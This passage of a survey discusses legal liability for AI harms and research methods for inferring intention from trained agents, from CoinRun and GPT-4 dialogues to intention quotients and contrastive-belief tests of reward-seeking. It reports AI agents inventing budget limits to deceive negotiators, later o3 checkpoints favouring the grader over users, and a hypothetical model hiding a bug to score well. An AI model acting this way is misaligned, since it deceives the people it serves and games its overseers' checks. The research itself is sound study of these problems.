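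*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, focuses on the developer's foresight. It argues that AI systems are opaque because developers often choose accuracy and efficiency over interpretability and predictability, and that developers shouldn't benefit when the result is hard to foresee. It recommends that courts relax the foreseeability requirement when deciding whether a developer owed the victim a duty of care. Courts would still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the carelessness was closely enough connected to the injury.

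Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* calls opacity a structural feature of how developers build and deploy AI systems, rather than a choice. If that is right, a developer can't be at fault for failing to make a system transparent, but may still be at fault for releasing one that nobody understands.

### The system's predictions as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would use a system's predictions as evidence of what its developer should have known. Courts would also examine the system's goals as evidence of intent and its safeguards as evidence of care. The system itself would never be liable. But if its logs showed that it had predicted a high risk of distressing a user, its developer couldn't claim that the distress was unforeseeable. Courts already use manufacturers' internal documents this way, such as Ford's cost-benefit analyses of the Pinto's fuel system.

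The predictions can also supply numbers for a test of negligence devised by the American judge Learned Hand. Under this test, a person is negligent if they omit a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). If an injury in the warehouse would cost $100,000, a probability of 0.2 justifies spending up to $20,000 to prevent it, while the robot's own estimate of 0.01 justifies only $1,000.

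So a system that underestimates a risk could give its developer a defence. To address this, Mukherjee and Chang hold developers to the standard of a prudent expert, who would understand how the model tends to fail. They also treat the information in a system's training data, and any explicit warnings in its logs, as evidence of what its developer should have known.

The second answer leads to the main objection. Developers train language models on a large part of the public internet, which contains warnings about almost every known danger. If courts treated developers as knowing all of it, almost every harm would be foreseeable. Mukherjee and Chang let courts decide how much of this knowledge to attribute to developers.

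Using logs as evidence also gives developers a reason to build systems that don't record risks. Mukherjee and Chang's framework partly counters this by treating a failure to test for weaknesses as evidence of carelessness. They also cite a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, in which Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new devices. They think a developer who ignores a system's logs is in a weaker position than the tugboat operators, who had no way to receive the weather warnings.

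### What a company could have found out

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a measure of what a company that uses AI knows. Some US courts already combine what different employees knew to decide what their employer knew. Naumov and Tao's logic treats groups in the same way, since a group can distinguish two states if any of its members can. Perrier adds the company's databases and AI systems, and scores its knowledge of a fact by how quickly and reliably it could establish that fact. For each procedure the company could use,

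score = (1 − ε) / (1 + T/τ)

where ε is the probability of an error, T is the expected time the procedure takes, and τ is a reference time that depends on the context. The company's score for the fact is the highest score of any available procedure.

Let τ be one hour. Searching a paper archive takes nine hours and has a 1 percent chance of error, so it scores 0.99/10, or about 0.10. An AI search takes six minutes and has a 10 percent chance of error, so it scores 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. If the threshold for knowledge is 0.7, a company that installs the AI search should know facts that it could previously have been excused for not knowing.

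Perrier uses these scores to define several legal categories:

- **Actual knowledge:** the company ran a procedure whose score was above a high threshold.
- **Constructive knowledge:** a good enough procedure was available, whether or not the company used it.
- **Wilful blindness:** the company knew that the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided a quick, reliable check.
- **Recklessness:** it relied on a procedure despite clear evidence that the procedure was unreliable.
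- **Negligence:** its systems could establish too few of the facts that matter legally.

In one example, an analyst at a drug company notices signs of a serious side effect during a trial. A simple test would confirm it, but her manager, afraid of losing regulatory approval, tells her not to run the test. The company is wilfully blind, so its failure to look counts against it. Under a purely subjective standard, the company would benefit from the manager's instruction. A company could still keep its scores low by never buying good search tools, but the negligence category is meant to cover this.

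The main objection is that the formula lets speed make up for unreliability. With τ at one hour, a one-hour search that is never wrong scores 0.5, and so does an instant answer that is wrong half the time. No threshold can separate them, even though the search provides knowledge and the instant answer is no better than tossing a coin. Setting separate limits for time and error would fix this.

### The decision to deploy

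Gervais and Nay would attribute an AI system's conduct to the people or companies it acts for, much as the law makes employers answer for their employees. Whether a court should treat the conduct as intentional would depend on five factors: how independently the system acted, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting was. They cite Ayres and Balkin for the view that AI has no intentions, and think this view overlooks how often the law already ascribes intent without examining anyone's mind. Both proposals make humans liable, so they differ less in practice than this disagreement suggests.

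In criminal cases, Gervais and Nay would judge what developers and deployers foresaw when they released the system. A deployer who knowingly takes a substantial risk can be reckless without foreseeing the exact harm. Gervais and Nay report two experiments as evidence of what deployers can now be expected to know. In 50 trials, an AI agent had to build a server while software errors kept blocking it, and it never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents invented budget limits to get a better deal, although their instructions didn't mention such tactics. A deployer who declines to run such stress tests in a high-risk field could count as wilfully blind.

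Gervais and Nay consider the objection that treating a system's conduct as intentional amounts to treating the system as a legal person. They answer that a court can attribute conduct for one purpose, such as a negligence claim, without doing so for others. Liability also stays with the human principal, and the system gains no rights. This is a good answer about legal status, but it doesn't settle how specific a deployer's foresight must be. Someone who knows that AI agents sometimes bluff about prices isn't necessarily aware of a substantial risk that a medical agent will deceive a patient.

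The same distinction applies to the warehouse robot. If the manufacturer knew that the robot couldn't tell people from other obstacles and still sold it for use in busy corridors, it consciously took the risk of the kind of injury the worker suffered. If the manufacturer knew only that robots sometimes behave unpredictably, it may have been careless not to test this one around people, but it would be harder to show that it was reckless.

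## Whether intention can be inferred from a trained agent's behaviour

Even if a manufacturer tests its warehouse robot around people and records everything it does, the records won't directly show what the robot was trying to do. Most definitions of intention depend on the agent's beliefs and utilities, which nobody can simply read off a trained neural network. Several research groups have therefore looked for ways to infer intention from behaviour.

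### Guaranteeing the outcome

Under the subjective definition by Ward and colleagues, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing it would make some other policy at least as good as the one the agent chose. Under their behavioural definition, the agent intends the outcome if it changes its policy when the outcome is guaranteed, which can be tested by experiment. For example, if Bob plans to damage his garage but leaves it alone once his insurer will pay him whatever he does, he had intended to collect the money.

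The formal version uses a policy oracle, Γ, a function that gives the policy the agent would adopt in each version of its environment. Let M be the ordinary environment. Let M′ be a version that fixes the variables in a set Y, in chosen settings, at the values they would have under the agent's ordinary policy. The agent behaviourally intends to cause the outcomes of O in setting e if Y includes O, e is among the chosen settings for every variable in O, and

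Γ(M′) ≠ Γ(M)

As in the subjective definition, no smaller set of variables or settings may have this effect. M describes the actual environment and doesn't need to include a utility function.

Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree under two assumptions. The first is that the agent is robustly optimal, meaning it adopts the policy with the highest expected utility in every altered version of its environment. Fixing outcomes at the values the current policy would produce doesn't change that policy's expected utility, so an optimal agent will abandon it only if another policy has become at least as good, which is the subjective condition.

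The second assumption is that the agent sticks to its policy only if that policy is strictly better than the alternative. Suppose Louis plants a bomb to kill Rufus, whose death is worth 100 to him. If Rufus is going to die anyway, planting the bomb and staying at home are equally good for Louis. The subjective definition treats a tie as enough for intention, but if Louis still planted the bomb, the behavioural test would miss his intention.

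The behavioural test doesn't require an investigator to choose a reference set, because the agent can switch to any of its options. This isn't always an advantage. The test wrongly implies that Daniel, the philanthropist, intends to support the schools but not the clinics. The 2018 definition gives the same result when its reference set contains every alternative.

It can also be hard to tell whether an agent has changed its policy. A thermostat turns off the heating when the room is warm, but it follows the same rule in every room. A neural network's rule is also fixed once it has stopped learning, and an experimenter can see only that the network acts differently in different circumstances. If that is enough to count as a change of policy, then the thermostat intends to keep the room warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition may apply to a very broad range of systems, and consider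 it more appropriate for systems that can be better modelled as rational agents.

### Coins, ambulances and bananas

The clearest application is to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Researchers trained an agent on levels where it started at the left end and the coin was always at the right end. When they later put a coin directly in front of the agent, it still carried on to the end of the level. Guaranteeing the coin didn't change the agent's behaviour, so by the behavioural definition it didn't intend to get the coin. A second agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had a coin in front of it, so by the same definition it did intend to get the coin.

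A complete test would have to check every minimal set of outcomes that includes the coin, which is infeasible. Ward and colleagues conclude only that the coin alone wasn't a sufficient reason for the first agent to run right. It could still have been one of several reasons, as the tax deduction was for the donor who also wanted to help people.

Ward and colleagues also tried the definition on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for an ambulance and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

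In another dialogue, Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked for breakfast ideas, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user mentioned a banana unprompted, it simply agreed that this was a good choice. If the user mentioned an apple, it kept hinting, so it intended "banana" and not "apple". They then added a rule that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 hinted at monkeys first and moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey", as one would expect if it intended the means as well as the end.

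These are demonstrations with a handful of dialogues, in which a reply counts as a change of policy if it differs in meaning. They also depart from the definition because it requires the experimenter to guarantee the outcome, while a prompt can only tell the model that the outcome is guaranteed. The model has to believe this, and the added sentence may affect it in other ways.

This happened when GPT-4 refused to translate the instructions for the explosive after the user had named it and claimed to already know how to make it. Read naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, even though an agent that wanted only to teach the user would have no reason to refuse. Under the definition, any change of policy is evidence of intention, even one that suggests a different motive.

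The added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named the explosive, so either could have caused the refusal. An experimenter could test this by naming the explosive without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the name, rather than the guarantee, would explain the refusal. A similar control would improve the ambulance test, since news of an ambulance might also make a user's account of a heart attack more believable.

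### Agency and the intention quotient

After an accident, investigators may have the agent's software and a record of what happened, but no experiments in which somebody guaranteed the outcome. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this situation that compares the agent's policy with the policies most and least likely to bring about the outcome.

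They model the world as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the available actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. From a given state s, let P_max and P_min be the highest and lowest probabilities of the event under any policy that the investigators allow for comparison. Let P_π be its probability under the agent's own policy. Then

agency: σ(s) = P_max − P_min

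intention quotient: ρ(s) = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Agency measures how much the agent could affect whether the event happened. The intention quotient is 1 if the agent did as much as possible to bring the event about and 0 if it did as much as possible to avoid it. For a sequence of states, the method averages the agency values and the intention quotients, giving quotients more weight in states where the agent had more agency.

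Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, and we look at two moments before the collision.

| Moment | P_min | P_π | P_max | Agency | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Car is already skidding | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

The average agency is 0.45 and the weighted quotient is (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0)/0.9, or about 0.67. Once the car was skidding, it did all it could to avoid the pedestrian, but this barely lowers the quotient because by then the car had little influence on the outcome.

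Multiplying a state's agency by its quotient gives P_π − P_min, which is how much riskier the agent's policy was than the safest one. This is the δ in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness, calculated for policies and using the investigators' probabilities. δ therefore combines how much the agent could have affected the risk, which agency measures, with how far it went towards causing the harm, which the quotient measures.

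The method requires thresholds for both quantities. In their case study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues require an average agency of at least 0.5 to draw a conclusion either way. They then report evidence of intention if the quotient is at least 0.75, and evidence that the behaviour was not intentional if it is 0.25 or less. They treat all other results as inconclusive.

The case study is a simulated accident on a slippery road. A pedestrian uses a crosswalk, a parked truck blocks the car's view, and the car hits the pedestrian. The model has about 120,000 states. To keep the comparison realistic, it excludes policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. In the original accident the car's quotient was 0.73, but its agency was only 0.18, so the result was inconclusive. (The product is 0.13, so the car's driving was on average 13 percentage points riskier than the safest policy.)

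When a result is inconclusive, the method generates similar scenarios and includes them in the averages. Here it varied where the road was slippery and by how much, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. After 20 additional scenarios, the average quotient had risen to 0.84 and the agency to 0.50, enough to count as evidence that the car intended to hit the pedestrian.

*Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba's 2025 doctoral thesis, describes how he and his colleagues designed this driver and two others that they compared with it.

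| Driver's design | Scenarios used | Quotient | Agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives to the end of the street, hitting the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Inconclusive |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The results match the designs, but this is a weak test because the researchers wrote the drivers' programs and chose the thresholds themselves. The thesis calls the thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices" and says that a proper validation would compare the results with people's judgments. The method keeps the car's and the pedestrian's movements the same in every scenario and uses only scenarios that end in a collision, so it partly judges a cautious driver on states that the driver would have braked to avoid.

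The thesis also defines commitment. An agent is committed to an outcome if, from some point in the sequence onwards, its quotient stays above a threshold whenever the outcome is neither almost impossible nor almost certain. This is a numerical counterpart of Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal, which an agent drops only when it believes it has succeeded or never will. The thesis proves that an agent's quotient for avoiding an outcome is 1 minus its quotient for reaching it, while its agency is the same for both. The cautious driver's quotient for avoiding the pedestrian is therefore 0.86.

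The thesis gives three reasons why some intentional agents don't follow the best policy for their goal. Their training may have stopped too early, they may have several goals to balance, or they may have trained in an environment slightly different from the real one. The method therefore accepts quotients below 1. But a quotient in the middle of the range can also indicate negligence or recklessness, as it does for the driver that ignores the pedestrian, so the quotient alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

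A high quotient can also mislead, because it doesn't depend on why the agent acted. The Strategic Bomber and the Terror Bomber could both have stayed at home, and both make the children's deaths certain, so each has an agency of 1 and a quotient of 1. The method therefore can't distinguish an intended harm from a foreseen side effect.

This method can't distinguish either of them from a mistake, because the model doesn't include beliefs. The thesis gives the example of a car that misreads 30 on speed limit signs as 80, so it accelerates to 80 km/h in slow zones. Under this method, its behaviour is evidence that it intends to speed. The thesis argues that, for other road users, a systematic fault like this is functionally equivalent to deliberate speeding. That is a good reason to take the car off the road, but an engineer wouldn't find a goal of speeding in its software.

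### Changing the pleasure or the damage

Compagno and Zennaro try to separate intended effects from side effects. In their example, smoking causes both pleasure and tar deposits in the lungs. Both effects always accompany smoking, so records of who smokes can't show which effect people smoke for. An experimenter could find out by intervening on each effect separately. If people smoke for pleasure, changing the pleasure will change how much they smoke, but changing the tar deposits won't.

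In their model, the agent's action is a function of what would happen to the target variable without the agent. They call this an intentional intervention and write it do⋆(X⋆ = f(y)), where X⋆ is the variable the agent sets, y is the value the target would otherwise have, and f is the agent's rule. For smoking, X⋆ is whether the agent smokes and y is the level of pleasure. The rule doesn't have to be rational. If somebody smoked to damage their lungs, the experiment would also reveal that.

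The model assumes not only that the agent knows the true causal structure but also that it acts quickly compared with changes in the outside variables, so that, for example, the weather stays the same while somebody turns on a heater. Compagno and Zennaro prove three main results:

- An intentional intervention doesn't create any causal cycles.
- If two independent causes share an effect, and an agent sets one of them according to what the effect would otherwise be, the data will show a dependence between the causes.
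- If an action has separate effects, intervening on each of them can identify the one the agent acts for.

The second result is a way to detect whether an agent is present. In a simulation with 10,000 records, the weather is bad half the time, and the heater, left alone, would be on at random half the time. The agent turns it on exactly when the room would otherwise be cold. The heater should therefore be on in about half of the bad-weather records and in none of the others, although the causal model has no link between the weather and the heater. An agent can be detected this way even if it is bad at its task. This one also turns off heaters that would have been on without it, so the room is cold a quarter of the time, as often as with no agent.

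A dependence like this could also mean that the causal model is wrong, for instance because an outdoor sensor controls the heater, so one can infer an agent only by assuming that the model is right. An agent can also be present without any dependence. An agent that set the heater at random would create none, and one that always did what the heater would have done anyway would leave no trace in the data.

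The smoking experiment is also limited if the agent plans. Compagno and Zennaro's proof compares what the agent does at two fixed levels of pleasure. Suppose smokers know the experimenter has fixed their pleasure, and cigarettes cost money. They would stop smoking at either level, because smoking would no longer affect their pleasure, and the comparison would miss their intention. Ward and colleagues' test compares the fixed case with the ordinary one, so it would detect the intention. Their test is therefore better for agents that understand the experiment, while Compagno and Zennaro's is better for agents that follow a simple rule.

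### Measures that don't look for a particular goal

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, propose to recognise intentional action from statistical patterns, without guessing at a goal. Drawing on neuroscience, they choose five features and give each a measure from information theory:

- **Conflict:** the agent's next action is hard to predict from its surroundings, which suggests that it had real alternatives.
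- **Control:** the agent acts despite cues that made its action less likely, such as a banknote on the pavement that might have distracted it on the way to work.
- **Memory:** past actions carry information about the next one.
- **Endogeny:** no single event in the surroundings predicts the next action.
- **Complexity:** events predict the action together in a way that they don't separately.

To illustrate the last two, suppose a robot opens a door when exactly one of two lights is on, and each light is on half the time, independently of the other. Neither light alone gives any information about what the robot will do, but the two together determine it.

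None of the features is sufficient for intention. For example, an agent that picks actions by throwing a die has as much conflict as possible. Pandžić and colleagues expect model-based agents, which plan using a model of the world, to score higher than model-free ones on control, memory, endogeny and complexity, but they haven't yet tested this. The conflict score may be a problem, because a robot that always chooses the best action for what it currently observes would score 0, just like a reflex, however carefully it planned.

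*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a scoring method to help developers and regulators decide how much oversight a system needs. Evaluators would score the system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, persistence over time and coherence. The average score would place it at one of five levels, the highest of which starts at 3.6. In a hypothetical example, an AI system that drafts and revises contracts scores about 3.0, the second-highest level. Its developers might then require a lawyer to approve key clauses, or limit how long the system can pursue a goal without supervision.

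Chiappetta and Mahari describe the test as unvalidated and warn that systems might behave differently during an evaluation. The average can also hide a low score on a dimension that matters a great deal for blame. A system that scored 0 for foresight and 4 for everything else would average 3.2, slightly above the contract system's average.

Both proposals measure how much a system's behaviour resembles that of an agent with intentions, but neither is designed to show which outcomes the system intends. Bratman's two bombers might get identical scores, since both plan ahead, resist distractions and stick to their plans.

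### Agents with no model of the world

A more basic doubt is whether model-free agents can have intentions at all. After training, such an agent just looks up which action to take in each state. It can't predict what its actions will do, so it seems to lack the beliefs that an intention would depend on.

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, by Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin, argues that a model-free agent can have intentions even though it looks up its actions instead of planning them. They compare this to System 1, the psychological term for fast, intuitive thinking. Philosophers often regard what people do out of habit, without deliberating, as intentional. The law is similar in some respects. Sleepwalkers may have a defence because they are unaware of what they are doing, but a person who loses control after being provoked has at most a partial excuse.

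To avoid relying on beliefs, Ashton and Franklin use another test from Antony Duff, which says that people intend the effects without which they would consider their action a failure. Many learning programs have a value function, which estimates the expected reward from each state. Ashton and Franklin suggest using this function to test for something like disappointment.

Suppose a coffee robot expects a reward of 9 when it starts the espresso machine. If no coffee comes out, it gets −1, which is far below its estimate, so the coffee was part of its aim. If it usually splashes the worktop and this time doesn't, the reward is no lower than expected, so the splash was a side effect. Comparing rewards with estimates in this way distinguishes aims from side effects, but it might also count lucky outcomes as aims. A recommender that gets extra viewing time when users fall asleep would receive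 less reward than expected when they stay awake, though it can't influence whether they do.

Ashton and Franklin conclude that a model-free agent can perhaps be called intentional, but only when considered together with its training environment. Similarly, a person's reasons for a habit may lie in how they acquired it. The agent can't explain its own actions, so an investigator would need a model of the world to explain them, and ideally access to the original training environment.

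This also affects how to interpret Ward and colleagues' test. A model-free agent may not respond usefully to a guaranteed outcome that it never met in training. If its behaviour doesn't change, it may lack the goal or be unable to adapt. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by retraining the agent in an environment that guarantees the outcome. If the new policy differs from the old one, the outcome was part of what training had made the agent pursue. The policy oracle would then describe the agent and its training together, which is close to Ashton and Franklin's conclusion.

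There is less doubt that an agent has beliefs if it adapts well. Ward and colleagues cite a result by Jon Richens and Tom Everitt that an approximately optimal policy oracle encodes an approximate causal model of its environment. A system that adapts well to every change therefore has something that can play the role of beliefs, even if its designers never gave it an explicit model. How widely a particular system adapts remains an open question.

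### Changing what a model believes

Another way to test for an aim is to change the agent's beliefs without changing the world. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this with language models. As in the CoinRun example, the problem is that a model can do the right thing for the wrong reason. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that tries to get a high score and one that tries to do what its users want will behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want.

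Changing only a model's beliefs about the grader wouldn't show whether it is seeking reward or trying to help users. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives an example from programming. Suppose a model learns that the grader prefers one way of writing a loop and starts writing loops that way. It may be doing so to get a high score, or because it has inferred that users share the grader's preference and is trying to help them.

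The researchers therefore taught models, through further training on artificial documents, that the grader wanted one thing and users or developers wanted another. They then measured how often each model did what each party wanted. Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run, which didn't include safety training. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

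This is better evidence about aims than the dialogues with GPT-4. The two beliefs predict different behaviour, so the experiment rules out an explanation that would otherwise fit the results. The models also acquired the beliefs in training rather than from the prompt, which makes it harder for them to recognise the test and behave accordingly. The further training might have changed more than the models' beliefs, but it would have to affect successive versions differently to explain why later ones favoured the grader more.

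The experiment doesn't show which harms would be side effects. Suppose a model hides a bug to get a high score, and the bug later costs a user money. Evidence that the model was trying to please the grader suggests that it didn't hide the bug in order to cost the user money. But that evidence doesn't establish whether the model foresaw the loss, or whether deceiving the user was a means to the high score or only a side effect of pursuing it.

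*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* notes that its method isn't specific to reward-seeking, so one could try to adapt it to these questions. To test whether deceiving the user was a means, an experimenter could teach one copy of the model that the user will overlook the bug whether or not the model hides it. If that copy no longer hides the bug, the original intended to deceive the user. To test whether the financial loss was a side effect, the experimenter could teach another copy that the user will lose the same amount anyway. If that copy still hides the bug, this is evidence that the loss was a side effect.

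It is difficult to change only one of a model's beliefs. A model that learns that the user will lose money anyway may infer that the user's program has other bugs, and that the grader will find those too. It might then stop hiding this bug because hiding it no longer protects its score, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model had wanted the user to lose money. Bennett's test of the two bombers had the same weakness, since its result depended on which of their other beliefs also changed. Intervening on a variable in a causal model leaves that variable's causes unchanged, but training a model on new documents to change one belief may also change the beliefs that led to it.
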